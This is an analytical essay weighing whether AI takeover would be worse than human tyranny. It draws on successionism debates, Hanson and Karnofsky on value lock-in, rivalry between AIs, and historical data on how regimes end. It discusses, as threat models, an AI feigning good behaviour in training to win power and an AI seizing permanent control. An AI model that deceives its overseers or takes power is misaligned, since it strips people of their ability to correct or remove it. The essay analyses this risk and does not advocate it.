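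Another objection is that good behaviour in training would not distinguish good goals from bad ones in a capable AI that wanted power. Such an AI would behave perfectly whatever its goals were, because bad behaviour would lose it the chance to take over. One reader argued that a character that never slips in any relevant situation is not a mask, and asked whether anyone had evidence that Claude 3.5 would turn nasty if it believed it had taken control of the world. A sceptic replied that an AI really in control would be very different from Claude 3.5 and much more capable.

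A commenter also collected some experiments on cooperation. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. People cooperated about 37 percent of the time. In another, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet models reliably learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o models came to betray one another. These models are now old, and the commenter noted that they had nothing to win or lose.

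The exchange that came closest to identifying an asymmetry between AI and human rule was about extinction. One reader argued that an AI takeover is much more likely to kill everyone, because almost no competent human wants that. Another replied that no human has ever had enough power for us to know. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and this reader thought that if he could have replaced anyone at will, he might well have killed more than 95 percent of humanity and left the rest powerless. The reader considered that ethically close to extinction. The first reader thought the two outcomes were extremely different, because survivors might one day reach a better world, and "if humans are extinct, that chance is gone forever". Here permanence does favour the human dictator over the AI, provided that he has not used AI to make his own rule permanent.

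### Worthy successors

Some people believe that nothing important is lost if worthy AI successors replace humanity. This report calls that view "successionism", a term Forethought credits to the AI researcher Andrew Critch. A successionist would not object to the change because it is permanent. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary in a philosophy journal, finds the idea in work by Hans Moravec from 1988 and Marvin Minsky from 1994. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Google's co-founder Larry Page arguing at a party in 2015 that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The technologist Jaron Lanier says in the same article that few people believe this but that they hold very influential positions.

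Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AIs or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. He reasoned that no government or consensus decides for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

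Even if all four steps are true, they don't show that succession would be good, and Sutton accepts that it could go badly. But he encourages people to think of AIs as offspring they can be proud of. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing the change "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he also thinks it is unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves.

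Sutton also compares AI rule with human misrule. When Patel objected that kinship with our successors is not much comfort, since the Nazis were human too, Sutton answered that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs. He added that humanity "has not had a super good track record" and that he is therefore open to change. Patel replied that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before agreeing to it. Later, Sutton said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. That condition excludes a takeover, which by definition happens against human wishes.

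The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI development to aim at a "worthy successor". The title of his interview with the astronomer Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, states one condition of worthiness. Scott Alexander gives a longer list in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, were distinct individuals, and had art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He is not sure they would have all of these. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to study physics, but not necessarily to make music. It is also unclear whether minds built by deep learning need whatever makes human brains conscious.

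Consciousness probably matters most. If the successors experienced nothing, nobody in their civilisation would have a life that went well, and a utilitarian would value it no more than an empty planet. Even conscious and cultured successors might not be enough, because the people they replaced would lose their lives or their say, and a successionist has to show that something outweighs that loss. Since the replacement would be permanent, the successors should also be better than whatever humans would have become, and better than the successors people could have built by taking more time.

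*Why I Am Not a Successionist* rejects the trade. Its author would not kill or sterilise family members to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and objects that successionists give this preference no weight. The author would accept very gradual change if each generation endorsed the next. Someone with this kind of loyalty to humanity would refuse the trade however many virtues the successors had.

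In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit looks instead at why successionism spreads. He suggests that it can relieve the discomfort of building something dangerous, and that dwelling on humanity's faults makes its replacement seem less tragic. Reciting the record of human misrule could have that effect. A comforting argument can still be correct, so this is a reason to examine the comparison carefully, not reject it.

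### Unintended goals and bad goals

Whether a misaligned AI could be a worthy successor, or even a tolerable ruler, depends partly on what "misaligned" means. If it means having bad goals, then a misaligned AI's rule is bad by definition, permanence makes the harm worse, and the comparison with human misrule fails without any evidence being considered. If it means having goals that the makers did not intend, the quality of the AI's rule is an open question. If a dictator commissions an AI to run his secret police and it refuses to hunt dissidents, it is misaligned with him, but his subjects are better off than they would be under an aligned AI that obeyed him perfectly.

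Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, examines whether extinction caused by a "value-misaligned" superintelligence would be bad, rather than assuming so from the label. A comment on *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* similarly objects that the word "disempowerment" covers some outcomes the commenter thinks are fine and others that would be much worse. A writer can therefore show that disempowerment is likely and leave readers to assume that the bad kind is likely too.

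Still, unintended goals could be good without being likely to be. Training can go wrong in many ways, and most goals unrelated to people would give an AI no reason to leave them land or food. Davidson's hopeful case depends on a specific failure, in which developers give an AI decent values and fail only to give it an aversion to seizing power. A supporter of the comparison needs some reason to expect most failures to look like that one.

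### Evidence that comes too late

The main reply to the multiplier view is that evidence about an irremovable ruler is useful only if it comes before the ruler takes power, which is when an AI with bad goals has the most reason to behave well. One reader of the newsletter edition of Davidson's essay asked Forethought whether people who handed control to AI could ever take it back.

Permanence therefore raises the standard of proof for accepting a ruler, even though it doesn't determine whether the rule would be good. An even chance of an excellent ruler might be worth taking for a single term of office but would be reckless for a permanent one. Human government doesn't have to meet this standard as long as people can still change it, because keeping it leaves the decision open. Since nobody gets to approve a takeover, the standard applies earlier, to people who decide to build systems that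 could take over, and to anyone who says a takeover would not matter.

Some people sympathetic to AI rule seem to accept this. One of Davidson's readers on LessWrong proposed an AI guardian with a fixed term, after which people could choose a different model or end the arrangement. A defender of successionism in *Alignment and Succession* urged people to think very carefully before making irreversible changes. But a fixed term wouldn't protect people from an AI that refuses to leave, so they would still need to check the guardian's character in advance.

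An AI takeover would resemble the handover of power from parents to children only if the AIs that came to power were numerous, divided and likely to change. Every generation leaves the world to children whose values it cannot check, and Sutton noted that children always end up with values that seem strange to their parents. But parents hand over power slowly, to a great many people who disagree with one another and will themselves grow old. If some of those people turn out to be monstrous, others can resist them.

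## The view that an AI's rule would end too

A third group doubts that an AI's rule would be permanent. Rome, the Third Reich and the Soviet Union all fell, although the Soviet Union's founders expected communism to be the final stage of history. People have claimed that many empires and ideologies would be permanent, and most of those claims have proved false. On this view, the burden of proof is on anyone who says that an AI would be the exception.

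### How far the record carries

The historical record is less one-sided than it sounds, because a list of past regimes by definition contains only regimes that ended. A fairer sample would be everything that people once expected to last, and some of those expectations could still prove correct. John Adams wrote in 1787 that American institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the remark prophetic, though only about 240 of those years have passed.

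The claim that a regime will eventually end is also weak, because it sets no limit on how long the regime lasts. Assadi points out that a world government could last a million years and still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth has left. If an AI ruled that long and people then regained control, someone who cares mainly about humanity's whole future would count the loss as perhaps a tenth of one percent of it, but about forty thousand generations would have lived under a ruler they could not remove.

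The fall of past regimes is much weaker evidence about an AI's rule than about another human regime. Suppose a historian lists 200 regimes, all of which ended. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this kind of induction, puts the chance that the next one will end too at 201 in 202. But the formula applies only if the next regime is like the others in whatever made them end, and all 200 consisted of people, who age, quarrel and have to find successors. An AI's rule could also end, but perhaps later and for other reasons.

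The number of fallen regimes matters less than why they fell. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a cause that doesn't depend on the ruler being human, which is the kind that would best support this view.

### Hanson on the cost of holding on

Hanson was answering Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the time. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky had suggested that regimes and ideologies come and go today, but that a society of "digital people" (minds that run on computers) could be much more stable. Whoever set up their virtual world could program it to reset whenever somebody was about to change the government.

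Hanson (2021), in *Will tech help totalitarians?*, replied that this kind of control is a large burden on a society. Rebellions succeed when people with enough local military power manage to coordinate. To prevent that, a totalitarian government has to employ spies, restrict useful news, and watch its own watchers. A rival society without these burdens will tend to beat it, as he thinks has already happened to many totalitarian governments. Resets would be an even larger burden, because Hanson expects digital minds to do nearly all the useful work. A ruler who reset them would replace a trained workforce with copies from generations ago, who know only how to do the old jobs. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, someone who appears to be Karnofsky answered that a ruler could reset the minds and keep the results of their research, which would reduce the loss.

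Hanson made exceptions for a government of the whole civilisation, which has no outside competitors, and for a place so much easier to defend than to attack that its rulers needn't fear competitors. He wrote that he does worry about such cases. The first exception is very close to what "takeover" means. An AI with decisive power over the world has no rival to lose to, so Hanson's argument is mostly a reason to doubt that one AI could reach that position, and a weaker reason to doubt that it could stay there.

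His costs also come from policing unwilling workers. An AI whose workers were copies of itself, with the same goals, might have few unwilling workers to police, and it would lose no output by guarding an idle human population.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson disputes MacAskill's argument that AI systems could fix one set of values in place because they could be immortal. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but it "consistently rots". The only scenario Hanson finds even remotely adequate for lock-in is one in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can compete, and he doubts that this will happen. Even then, he expects that AI to meet alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

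Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) is also sceptical, and its list of contentious claims includes MacAskill's view that societies are malleable early in their history and rigid later.

An AI might have technical ways to stop its goals from drifting. Even if Hanson is right that it can't, drift would help people only if it led the AI to let them govern, and none of his examples shows drift tending in a particular direction. For instance, a bank's aims may change beyond recognition over 200 years, but this doesn't usually make the bank more willing to hand itself over to others.

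As a remedy, MacAskill wanted international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, and hoped for a long period, perhaps centuries, in which humanity would debate its values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson also objected that an authority strong enough to limit competition in this way could itself become permanent.

### What Karnofsky gave up and what he kept

In November 2021, a few months after Hanson's first post, Karnofsky wrote in *Weak point in "most important century"* that lock-in was one of the weakest parts of his essay series arguing that this century may be the most important in history. He called his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Past emperors would often have liked to keep things as they were, he wrote, but they failed because they died, new generations replaced the people they had ruled, they couldn't monitor everything, and droughts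 and shortages upset their plans. He added that many modern governments have not wanted to freeze things, because their voters expect improvement. Karnofsky thinks that advanced technology could weaken all of these causes, but that it is much less likely to remove competition between societies, which was Hanson's cause.

He did describe three ways in which competition might stop. The first developer of AI that can automate science might turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of progress. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and promise to leave one another alone. Or settlements in space might be so easy to defend that nobody attacks them.

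Karnofsky also noticed that the argument that nothing lasts applies to open societies too. A society that can still change may lock itself in at any later date and then never get out. If the chance of lock-in were 1 percent per century, a society would have only about a 37 percent chance of still being open after 10,000 years.

His most important point for the asymmetry is that even if lock-in turned out to be impossible, advanced AI would still lead to a world that people no longer steer, and this century would still be the last chance to influence how that happened. The collected edition of the Cold Takes essays gives his rough odds, assuming that AI able to automate science arrives this century. He puts the chance that people stop being the main force at 50 percent or more, and the chance that stable civilisations with fixed values fill the galaxy at 25 percent or more. He evidently takes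 seriously a future in which people stop being the main force but nothing else is permanently settled.

### When one AI ruler falls

In a passage that Hanson quotes, MacAskill accepts that many AIs might take over, rather than the single ruler usually pictured in lock-in. If they had different goals and none could defeat the rest, no single set of goals would be locked in. AI rulers might then fall as often as human ones have.

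Assadi's work suggests what such a world could be like. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and his main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, an outcome no one had chosen.

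Farming states then rose and fell for millennia. When one collapsed, other farmers usually took the land, and hunter-gatherers almost never got it back. A forager in 3000 BC who predicted that no farming kingdom would last forever would have been right, but would have been wrong to expect foragers to regain their land as a result. Similarly, Karnofsky remarks that some past century may have been the most important one for chimpanzees. Hundreds of human empires have fallen since then, and chimpanzees have not regained anything as a result.

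A fallen human tyrant is succeeded by another human, who may even come from among the people he oppressed, but an AI ruler's most likely successor is whoever was strong enough to bring it down, which would probably be another AI. That would be a recovery in the sense that the bad rule had ended, and also in the sense that something better had replaced it if the new ruler treated people better. But people would still not have regained their say in how the world is run, and those who had died would still be dead.

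How long people would wait to regain control depends on how long each AI ruler lasts and how likely people are to regain control when one falls. If each ruler lasts a century on average and each fall gives people a one in ten chance, they would wait about a thousand years on average. If the chance is one in a thousand, they would wait about a hundred thousand years, and if it is zero, they would never regain control, however short the reigns. Hanson's arguments mostly concern how long a reign lasts, so a defender of the asymmetry can concede that no AI ruler would last and still hold that people would not regain control.

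The contrast with human misrule is weaker for an individual subject. A peasant whose cruel king was replaced by another did not recover much either, and it did not help him that both kings were human. The contrast is stronger for a whole people or for the species, because human successions have sometimes passed power to those who lacked it.

### Two AIs and the people between them

Rivalry between AIs might still let people regain power if the rivals needed them. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, control the world between them. A has 50 units of military and industrial strength and B has 46. People depend on both for food and electricity, but they also have 6 units of their own because they can, for instance, run mines and repair power lines. With their help B would have 52 units and could beat A, so both AIs have a reason to compete for human support. People can change the outcome only if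 their strength is greater than the gap between the rivals, so if A had 60 units and B had 40, their help would make no difference.

They also have to be expensive to replace. Another commenter on Hanson's 2021 post observed that a landlord treats a reliable tenant well because finding a new one costs money, and that farmers would treat dairy cows even worse than they do now if they could photocopy them. The comment was about digital workers, but it applies to human ones too. If B can build machines to do the same work for the price of 1 unit, it has no reason to pay people more than that.

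People must also be able to refuse. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *the technology of liberalism* points out that a slave in a diamond mine can be very productive, and argues that people gain much more political influence from the means of attack being widely spread than from being useful. For example, Assadi notes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but that its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. If the 6 human units consist of labour under guard, A or B can seize them. People can bargain if the units include the ability to cut off a rival's electricity, provided that people act together and B cannot buy off the few technicians it needs.

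Even then, B might promise people self-government before the war and break the promise once A was gone. Assadi calls this a commitment problem and counts it among the main reasons rational states fail to reach mutually beneficial agreements. People would need B to give them something in advance that it could not easily take back, such as weapons and their own power supply. Alternatively, they could keep switching sides so that neither AI ever won, but this would work only while the rivalry lasted.

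A and B might also settle with each other. War destroys things that both sides want, so rivals who agree on who would win should prefer to divide those things without fighting. States often can't do this because they can't prove their strength without exposing it, and they can't bind themselves to a deal. Assadi suggests that future technology could ease both problems, for example with cryptographic proofs that reveal only what the other side needs to know. Two AIs that could bargain this way would have much less use for human allies.

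Poland has experienced both outcomes. Russia, Prussia and Austria finished dividing it among themselves in 1795, and for most of the next 120 years the three rivals shared an interest in keeping it divided. In the First World War they fought on opposite sides, and in 1916 Germany and Austria-Hungary promised the Poles a kingdom, partly because they hoped to recruit Polish soldiers. By the end of 1918 all three empires had collapsed and Poland was independent. It also had an army, which it needed in 1920 when Soviet forces marched on Warsaw. People living under rival AIs would be in a comparable position only if the AIs needed human soldiers or workers and could not build replacements for them.

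Ownership might also give people leverage. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a future in which digital minds do the work while retired humans live off fast-growing investments. But investors rely on others to enforce their claims. Rival AIs might enforce them if they traded under the same property rules and feared that robbing people would undermine those rules. If the AIs could exclude people without endangering their own contracts, human investors would have no protection.

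Hanson has also argued, in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, that competition between large organisations "keeps them tolerable". Competition does this for customers and employees who can go elsewhere, but competition between slave traders did nothing for the people they sold.

Rivalry between AIs could even make people worse off, because feeding a population that contributes nothing is the kind of burden that Hanson expects competition to penalize. If two AIs start out equally strong, but A looks after people and therefore grows by 9 percent a year while B neglects them and grows by 10, B will be twice as strong as A after about 76 years. A kind AI without rivals could go on looking after people for as long as it wanted to.

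## How human tyrannies, wars and state failures ended, and what was not recovered

The argument that an AI's misrule would be permanent where human misrule has not been assumes that human misrule ends because people overthrow it, reform it or outlast it. Those who expect an AI's rule to end too rely on the same history. How true this assumption is depends on what counts as recovery. A bad government can fall without a better one replacing it, and even a better one cannot bring back the people who died.

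### Four tyrannies

Foreign armies ended Nazi rule. Hitler had outlawed every rival party by the summer of 1933, and every German attempt to kill him failed, including the bomb that officers planted at his headquarters in July 1944. The Allies removed him in a war that killed something like 27 million people from the Soviet Union alone. Germany is therefore an odd example of a people recovering from its rulers, since the recovery depended mostly on outsiders. What came next in each half of the country depended largely on whose army had occupied it.

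The worst of Soviet misrule ended almost forty years before the regime did. Stalin died in March 1953, and later that month his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. State killing fell steeply after his death, as the economist Bryan Caplan notes on Econlib (2005), but the Communist Party held power until 1991. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then became democracies and have remained so. Uzbekistan went straight into a new autocracy, and Russia had about a decade of competitive elections before Vladimir Putin's government left them with little real competition.

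Mao Zedong's successors also loosened control, but they never gave it up. Mao died in September 1976, and within a month his successors had arrested his closest radical allies, including his widow. From 1978 Deng Xiaoping let farmers sell what they grew and private firms open, and most Chinese people became much richer and much safer from their own government. But the party that ruled under Mao still rules, and nobody can vote it out. Deng's generation put a two-term limit on the presidency in the 1982 constitution so that no one would rule for life again, but only the party could enforce the limit, and in 2018 the legislature removed it for Xi Jinping.

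North Korea's dictatorship has not ended. Kim Il-sung founded the state in 1948, his son inherited it in 1994, and his grandson inherited it in 2011. The regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least a couple of hundred thousand people, and in 2017 it passed the age at which the Soviet Union collapsed. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), still places North Korea among the least democratic countries in the world. The regime may well fall one day, but a North Korean born in the year it was founded would now be 78, and many of that generation have died without seeing another government.

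In an Econlib post summarising his chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, Caplan says the best one can say of the totalitarian states is that the main ones did not last very long. He asks whether their short lives were "inherent or accidental". If such states are bound to fail quickly, they hardly count as a catastrophic risk, but if they failed through bad luck and later dictators could learn from their mistakes, they are among the most important risks to prevent. He thinks their weak point is succession, because a totalitarian state lasts only if each generation of rulers is as committed as the one before. As long as freer countries exist, its rising officials have to learn from them or let their own country fall behind, and what they see abroad undermines their commitment.

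The four cases do not settle the question. Nazi Germany might have lasted much longer if Hitler had not attacked the Soviet Union, but the attack was no accident, because conquering the east was one of the main aims of Nazism. The Soviet Union fits Caplan's account well, since Mikhail Gorbachev, who loosened the system until it collapsed, had risen through it. North Korea fits poorly, because the Kims kept their people away from outside influence, let South Korea become many times richer, and still stayed in power. So a regime can sometimes survive falling behind, at least when a powerful neighbour is willing to support it.

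### After a dictator falls

A longer list gives a better idea of what is typical. *New Data Set*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, covers 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the formal and informal rules that decide who can lead and who has a say in choosing leaders, so a dictator can fall without his regime falling. When assassins killed Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, took over and kept the same system. When protesters drove out the shah of Iran in 1979, clerics built a new autocracy on different rules. When Zine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in 2011, officers and politicians who had supported him helped move the country towards democracy.

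Autocrats are usually succeeded by other autocrats, and a transition to democracy like Tunisia's is the least common outcome. Out of every 100 changes of leader in an autocracy, about 55 left the regime in place and about 45 ended it. More than half of those 45 brought in another autocracy, so fewer than 23 led to democracy.

How long a tyranny lasts depends on what counts as its end. Geddes and colleagues find that an autocratic leader lost power after about seven years on average, while the median autocratic regime lasted 14. The median unbroken stretch of autocracy, which ends only when democracy arrives, was 23 or 28 years in two older data sets. The 14-year figure is roughly consistent with these longer ones. If each autocratic regime lasts 14 years and another follows it half the time, a country has two in a row on average, for a total of 28 years.

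How long an autocracy lasts also depends on its type. In a typical year, about 13 percent of military regimes collapsed, but only about 2 percent of monarchies did. At constant rates, a military regime would last about eight years on average and a monarchy about fifty. People therefore have more reason to hope they will outlive a military regime than an absolute monarchy.

How a regime falls matters even more. Democracy followed in fewer than one in five cases where the regime was forced out by a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion, but in nearly three quarters of cases where it lost an election or its own insiders changed the rules. Geddes and colleagues warn that they have not controlled for other differences between these countries, and places with good prospects for democracy may also have rulers who leave quietly. Still, the asymmetry's first premise treats overthrow and reform as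 routes to the same outcome, and on this evidence reform leads to it far more often.

Reform is least likely in personalist dictatorships, where a single ruler decides policy and appointments without a strong party or a united army to restrain him. Force ended more than 80 percent of these regimes. Their rulers have good reason to stay in power, since 69 percent were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing office, compared with 37 percent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. They seldom negotiate, so their opponents turn to violence, and the country then has few institutions left on which to build a better government.

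The end of bad rule was a disaster for some of the people who had lived under it. Among eight countries that got rid of an autocratic monarchy after 1945, only Nepal replaced it with democracy. Yemen, Ethiopia and Afghanistan went into long civil wars, and Libya and Iraq eventually came under the rule of Muammar Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein. Geddes and colleagues suggest that the fall of these monarchs arguably left most of their subjects worse off.

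Democracy became a more likely successor to a collapsed regime after the Cold War ended. About two thirds of the dominant-party regimes that collapsed after 1990 gave way to democracy, as did about half of the personalist ones. But even the fall of communism had mixed results. Of the 16 communist states that existed in 1988, five broke up or merged with a neighbour, Afghanistan fell to warlords, five became democracies, and in the other five the old party was still in power more than twenty years later. Of the 22 new states that emerged, 12 started as democracies, nine as autocracies and one under international control.

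These odds don't predict what will happen in a particular country. Writing during the Arab Spring, Geddes and colleagues counted Tunisia as the one new democracy it had produced, but Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021 and has ruled as an autocrat since. They also described Syria's regime as "falling as we write", and Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

### Two centuries of regimes

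*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes of every kind in 197 countries and colonies between 1789 and 2016. It opens with the remark that "all political regimes eventually die", though its data cannot prove this because some of the regimes were still standing in 2016. The rate of breakdown has varied widely. In 1848, a year of revolutions across Europe, about 20 percent of existing regimes broke down. Between 1880 and the First World War, the yearly figure was between 1 and 5 percent. A regime that faces a constant 20 percent chance of ending each year lasts five years on average. At 5 percent it lasts 20 years, and at 1 percent a hundred.

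Djuve and colleagues identify two turbulent periods, from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995, each followed by a calmer one. Most of the years that Geddes and colleagues studied fall in the second turbulent period. Fourteen years may therefore be too low an estimate of how long a dictatorship that takes power today will last.

How long regimes last varies as much by country as by period. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig's *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?* names Bolivia as the country with the shortest average regime lifespan. Their data set lists 45 Bolivian regimes since 1784, or about one every five years, compared with seven in Sweden since 1789 and six in Japan since 1615. One of the Japanese regimes, the Tokugawa shogunate, lasted about 250 years, or some ten generations.

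Many of the 1,900 endings have little to do with recovering from tyranny. Djuve and colleagues record the end of a regime when a country that already held contested elections gave women the vote, when a colony passed to local rule, or when monarchies merged. They also count smaller changes than Geddes and colleagues, who treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single monarchy. Djuve and colleagues divide those years at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953, which removed an elected prime minister. In the countries and years that both teams cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes. The large number of endings therefore shows that people often change the rules of government, but not that they often escape bad government.

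The asymmetry's first premise also overstates the role of "people" in ending regimes. Insiders were responsible for most endings, which matters for whether similar causes would work against an AI. Coups were the most common way for a regime to end, counting those by civilians and soldiers together. When the two are counted separately, the largest category was change directed by the rulers themselves, other than liberalisation, followed by military coups and then liberalisation guided by the rulers. Popular uprisings were much less frequent. Very few regimes ended mainly because the leader died of natural causes, although a death can start a slower change, as Stalin's and Mao's did.

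Djuve and colleagues find that regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features break down more often than full democracies or full autocracies, so the harshest governments are not the most fragile. One explanation they report is that a mixed regime can't frighten its opponents into silence, as a full autocracy can, and has no reliable way to let them compete for office. Poverty and economic slumps also make breakdown more likely, so people may have to endure economic hardship as well as misrule before their government falls.

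### Democracies that came back, and went again

A country that has been democratic before might recover more easily than one building democracy for the first time. Marina Nord, a political scientist at the V-Dem Institute, counts 198 episodes of autocratization (periods in which a country became substantially less democratic) between 1900 and 2023. In 102 of them, or 52 percent, the country reversed course, which she calls a U-turn.

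*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts a turnaround when a substantial fall in a country's score on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, quickly leads to a substantial rise. The rise has to be a reaction to the fall, as when Zambians voted out an increasingly authoritarian president in 2021. The paper finds 98 turnarounds in data up to 2022, and 93 percent of them brought the country back to roughly its earlier level or above it. In the last thirty years of the data, 70 percent of declines turned around within five years of stopping.

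*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion from similar material. Of the countries that have gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994, nearly 90 percent failed to keep their regained level of democracy for five years. Before 1994, most such countries kept it for at least that long. Mali and Malawi were the only two to do so since then, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

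Both results can be correct because the two teams count recoveries differently. Suppose a democracy falls from 0.6 to 0.4 on the index, climbs back to 0.6, and drops to 0.45 three years later. Nord and colleagues would count a successful U-turn followed by a new decline, while Bianchi and colleagues would count a failure. If a dictatorship fell from 0.3 to 0.2 and climbed back to 0.3, Nord and colleagues would also count a U-turn, but Bianchi and colleagues would leave the case out because the country was never a democracy. Of 68 U-turns up to 2022 in which a country regained roughly its earlier level, 36 were of this kind, beginning and ending outside democracy.

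The V-Dem count is more useful for judging whether bad rule ends, while the five-year test, though strict, is better suited to judging whether something better replaces it. Bianchi and colleagues cite Brazil as a fragile turnaround because the country is still polarised and Jair Bolsonaro's appointees and supporters still have influence. But Brazilians voted Bolsonaro out in 2022 and can vote out his successor, which is all that Popper asked of a democracy.

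A country may not recover after removing a ruler, because his appointees can stay in office and his successors can misuse power too. In Sri Lanka, Mahinda Rajapaksa spent ten years weakening the courts and filling institutions with loyalists, who stayed and obstructed reform after he lost the presidency in 2015. His successor, Maithripala Sirisena, had promised to limit presidential power, but in 2018 he dismissed his prime minister and tried to install Rajapaksa in the job. A year later, Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency. Poland's new government, elected in 2023, faced a constitutional court that its predecessor had packed. Obeying the court would stall reform, but ignoring it would repeat the offence the government had promised to correct.

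New leaders may also come to like the powers they inherit. Hakainde Hichilema, whom Zambia's previous president had jailed on invented treason charges, won the 2021 election with a promise to govern by the rules. He repealed the law against criticising the president. But the economy stayed weak, people grew impatient, and his government began to stop opposition parties from organising.

Democracies seem more likely to recover if they do so quickly. According to the V-Dem Institute's January 2025 policy brief *U-turns*, countries that recovered usually did so within about five years of the start of the decline, and after ten years a reversal becomes "close to impossible". This is partly a result of the definition, because a U-turn has to be a reaction to the original decline, and that link weakens with time. Chileans lost their democracy in 1973 and had an elected president again in 1990,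 but Nord and colleagues treat Augusto Pinochet's regime as a durable dictatorship, so the return does not count as a U-turn. Recovery is still possible after ten years, but it has to start from whatever the dictatorship has left in place.

North Korea cannot appear in these statistics because its democracy score has always been too low to fall substantially, and a turnaround is counted only after such a fall. Rates of recovery from autocratization therefore leave out some of the people for whom recovery would matter most.

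### Misrule at the end of 2025

Nord and colleagues (2026) count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies, up from 50 percent twenty years earlier. Forty-four countries were becoming less democratic, and only 18 were becoming more so. The level of democracy experienced by the average person in the world was back to where it was in 1978, so nearly all the gains that began with Portugal's 1974 revolution had been lost.

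India accounts for much of the rise from 50 to 74 percent. It has almost 18 percent of the world's population, and V-Dem counted it as a democracy in 2005 but now counts it as an autocracy. The decline looks milder if every country is given equal weight, and the average level of democracy has then fallen only to where it was in 1995. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, notes that V-Dem's count of democracies fell only from 96 to 90 between 2016 and 2022, but he still finds the trend worrying. He lists 24 democracies that slid backwards, 12 of which became electoral autocracies, which hold elections that are not free and fair.

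According to the 2026 report, autocracies that start to democratise succeed about 70 percent of the time. But few are starting, and new declines in democracy begin while old ones continue.

The claims that tyranny has always ended and that it has never ended can therefore both be true, because the first is about particular regimes and the second is about the practice. This partly answers the critic who asked why the asymmetry is based on comparing single human regimes with AI rule as a whole. When regimes turn over, people get periods of relief from tyranny. If a country alternates between 28 years of autocracy and 28 years of democracy, its people can dismiss their rulers half the time, and a person who lives to 80 will almost certainly see some of each. Under a ruler who never leaves, that person would see only autocracy. But the critic has a point about the level of the comparison, because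 the human alternative to permanent AI rule is this alternation, with its long stretches of misrule, and not a world without tyranny.

### Wars and collapsed states

Wars can also resume after they end. Sudan's first civil war ended with a peace agreement in 1972, and a second began in 1983, when the government broke its promise of autonomy for the south. That war ended in 2005, and the south became independent in 2011. Civil war broke out in South Sudan in 2013 and in Sudan again in 2023.

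A history of war does not make further war inevitable. France fought Prussia and its German allies in 1870, and Germany in 1914 and again in 1940. For most of that time, a sensible observer would have predicted another war, but the two countries recovered and have not fought each other for more than eighty years.

Somalia is the best-known case of a state that failed and took decades to recover even partly. Rebels drove out the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre in January 1991 but could not agree on who should replace him, and for the next twenty years no government controlled the country. For a farmer near Mogadishu, this was worse than Barre's rule. A famine that began in late 2010 killed about 260,000 people, roughly half of them young children. Somalia has had an internationally recognised federal government since 2012, but al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group, has kept control of much of the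 rural south. Geddes and colleagues put countries with no central government in a separate category in their data, so they do not count Somalia under the warlords as a tyranny.

The north-west of Somalia did better. Clan elders in Somaliland declared independence in 1991, negotiated a peace with little outside help, and built a government whose presidents have lost elections and left office. Somali society and the dictatorship, which both regions shared, therefore cannot by themselves explain the long collapse further south.

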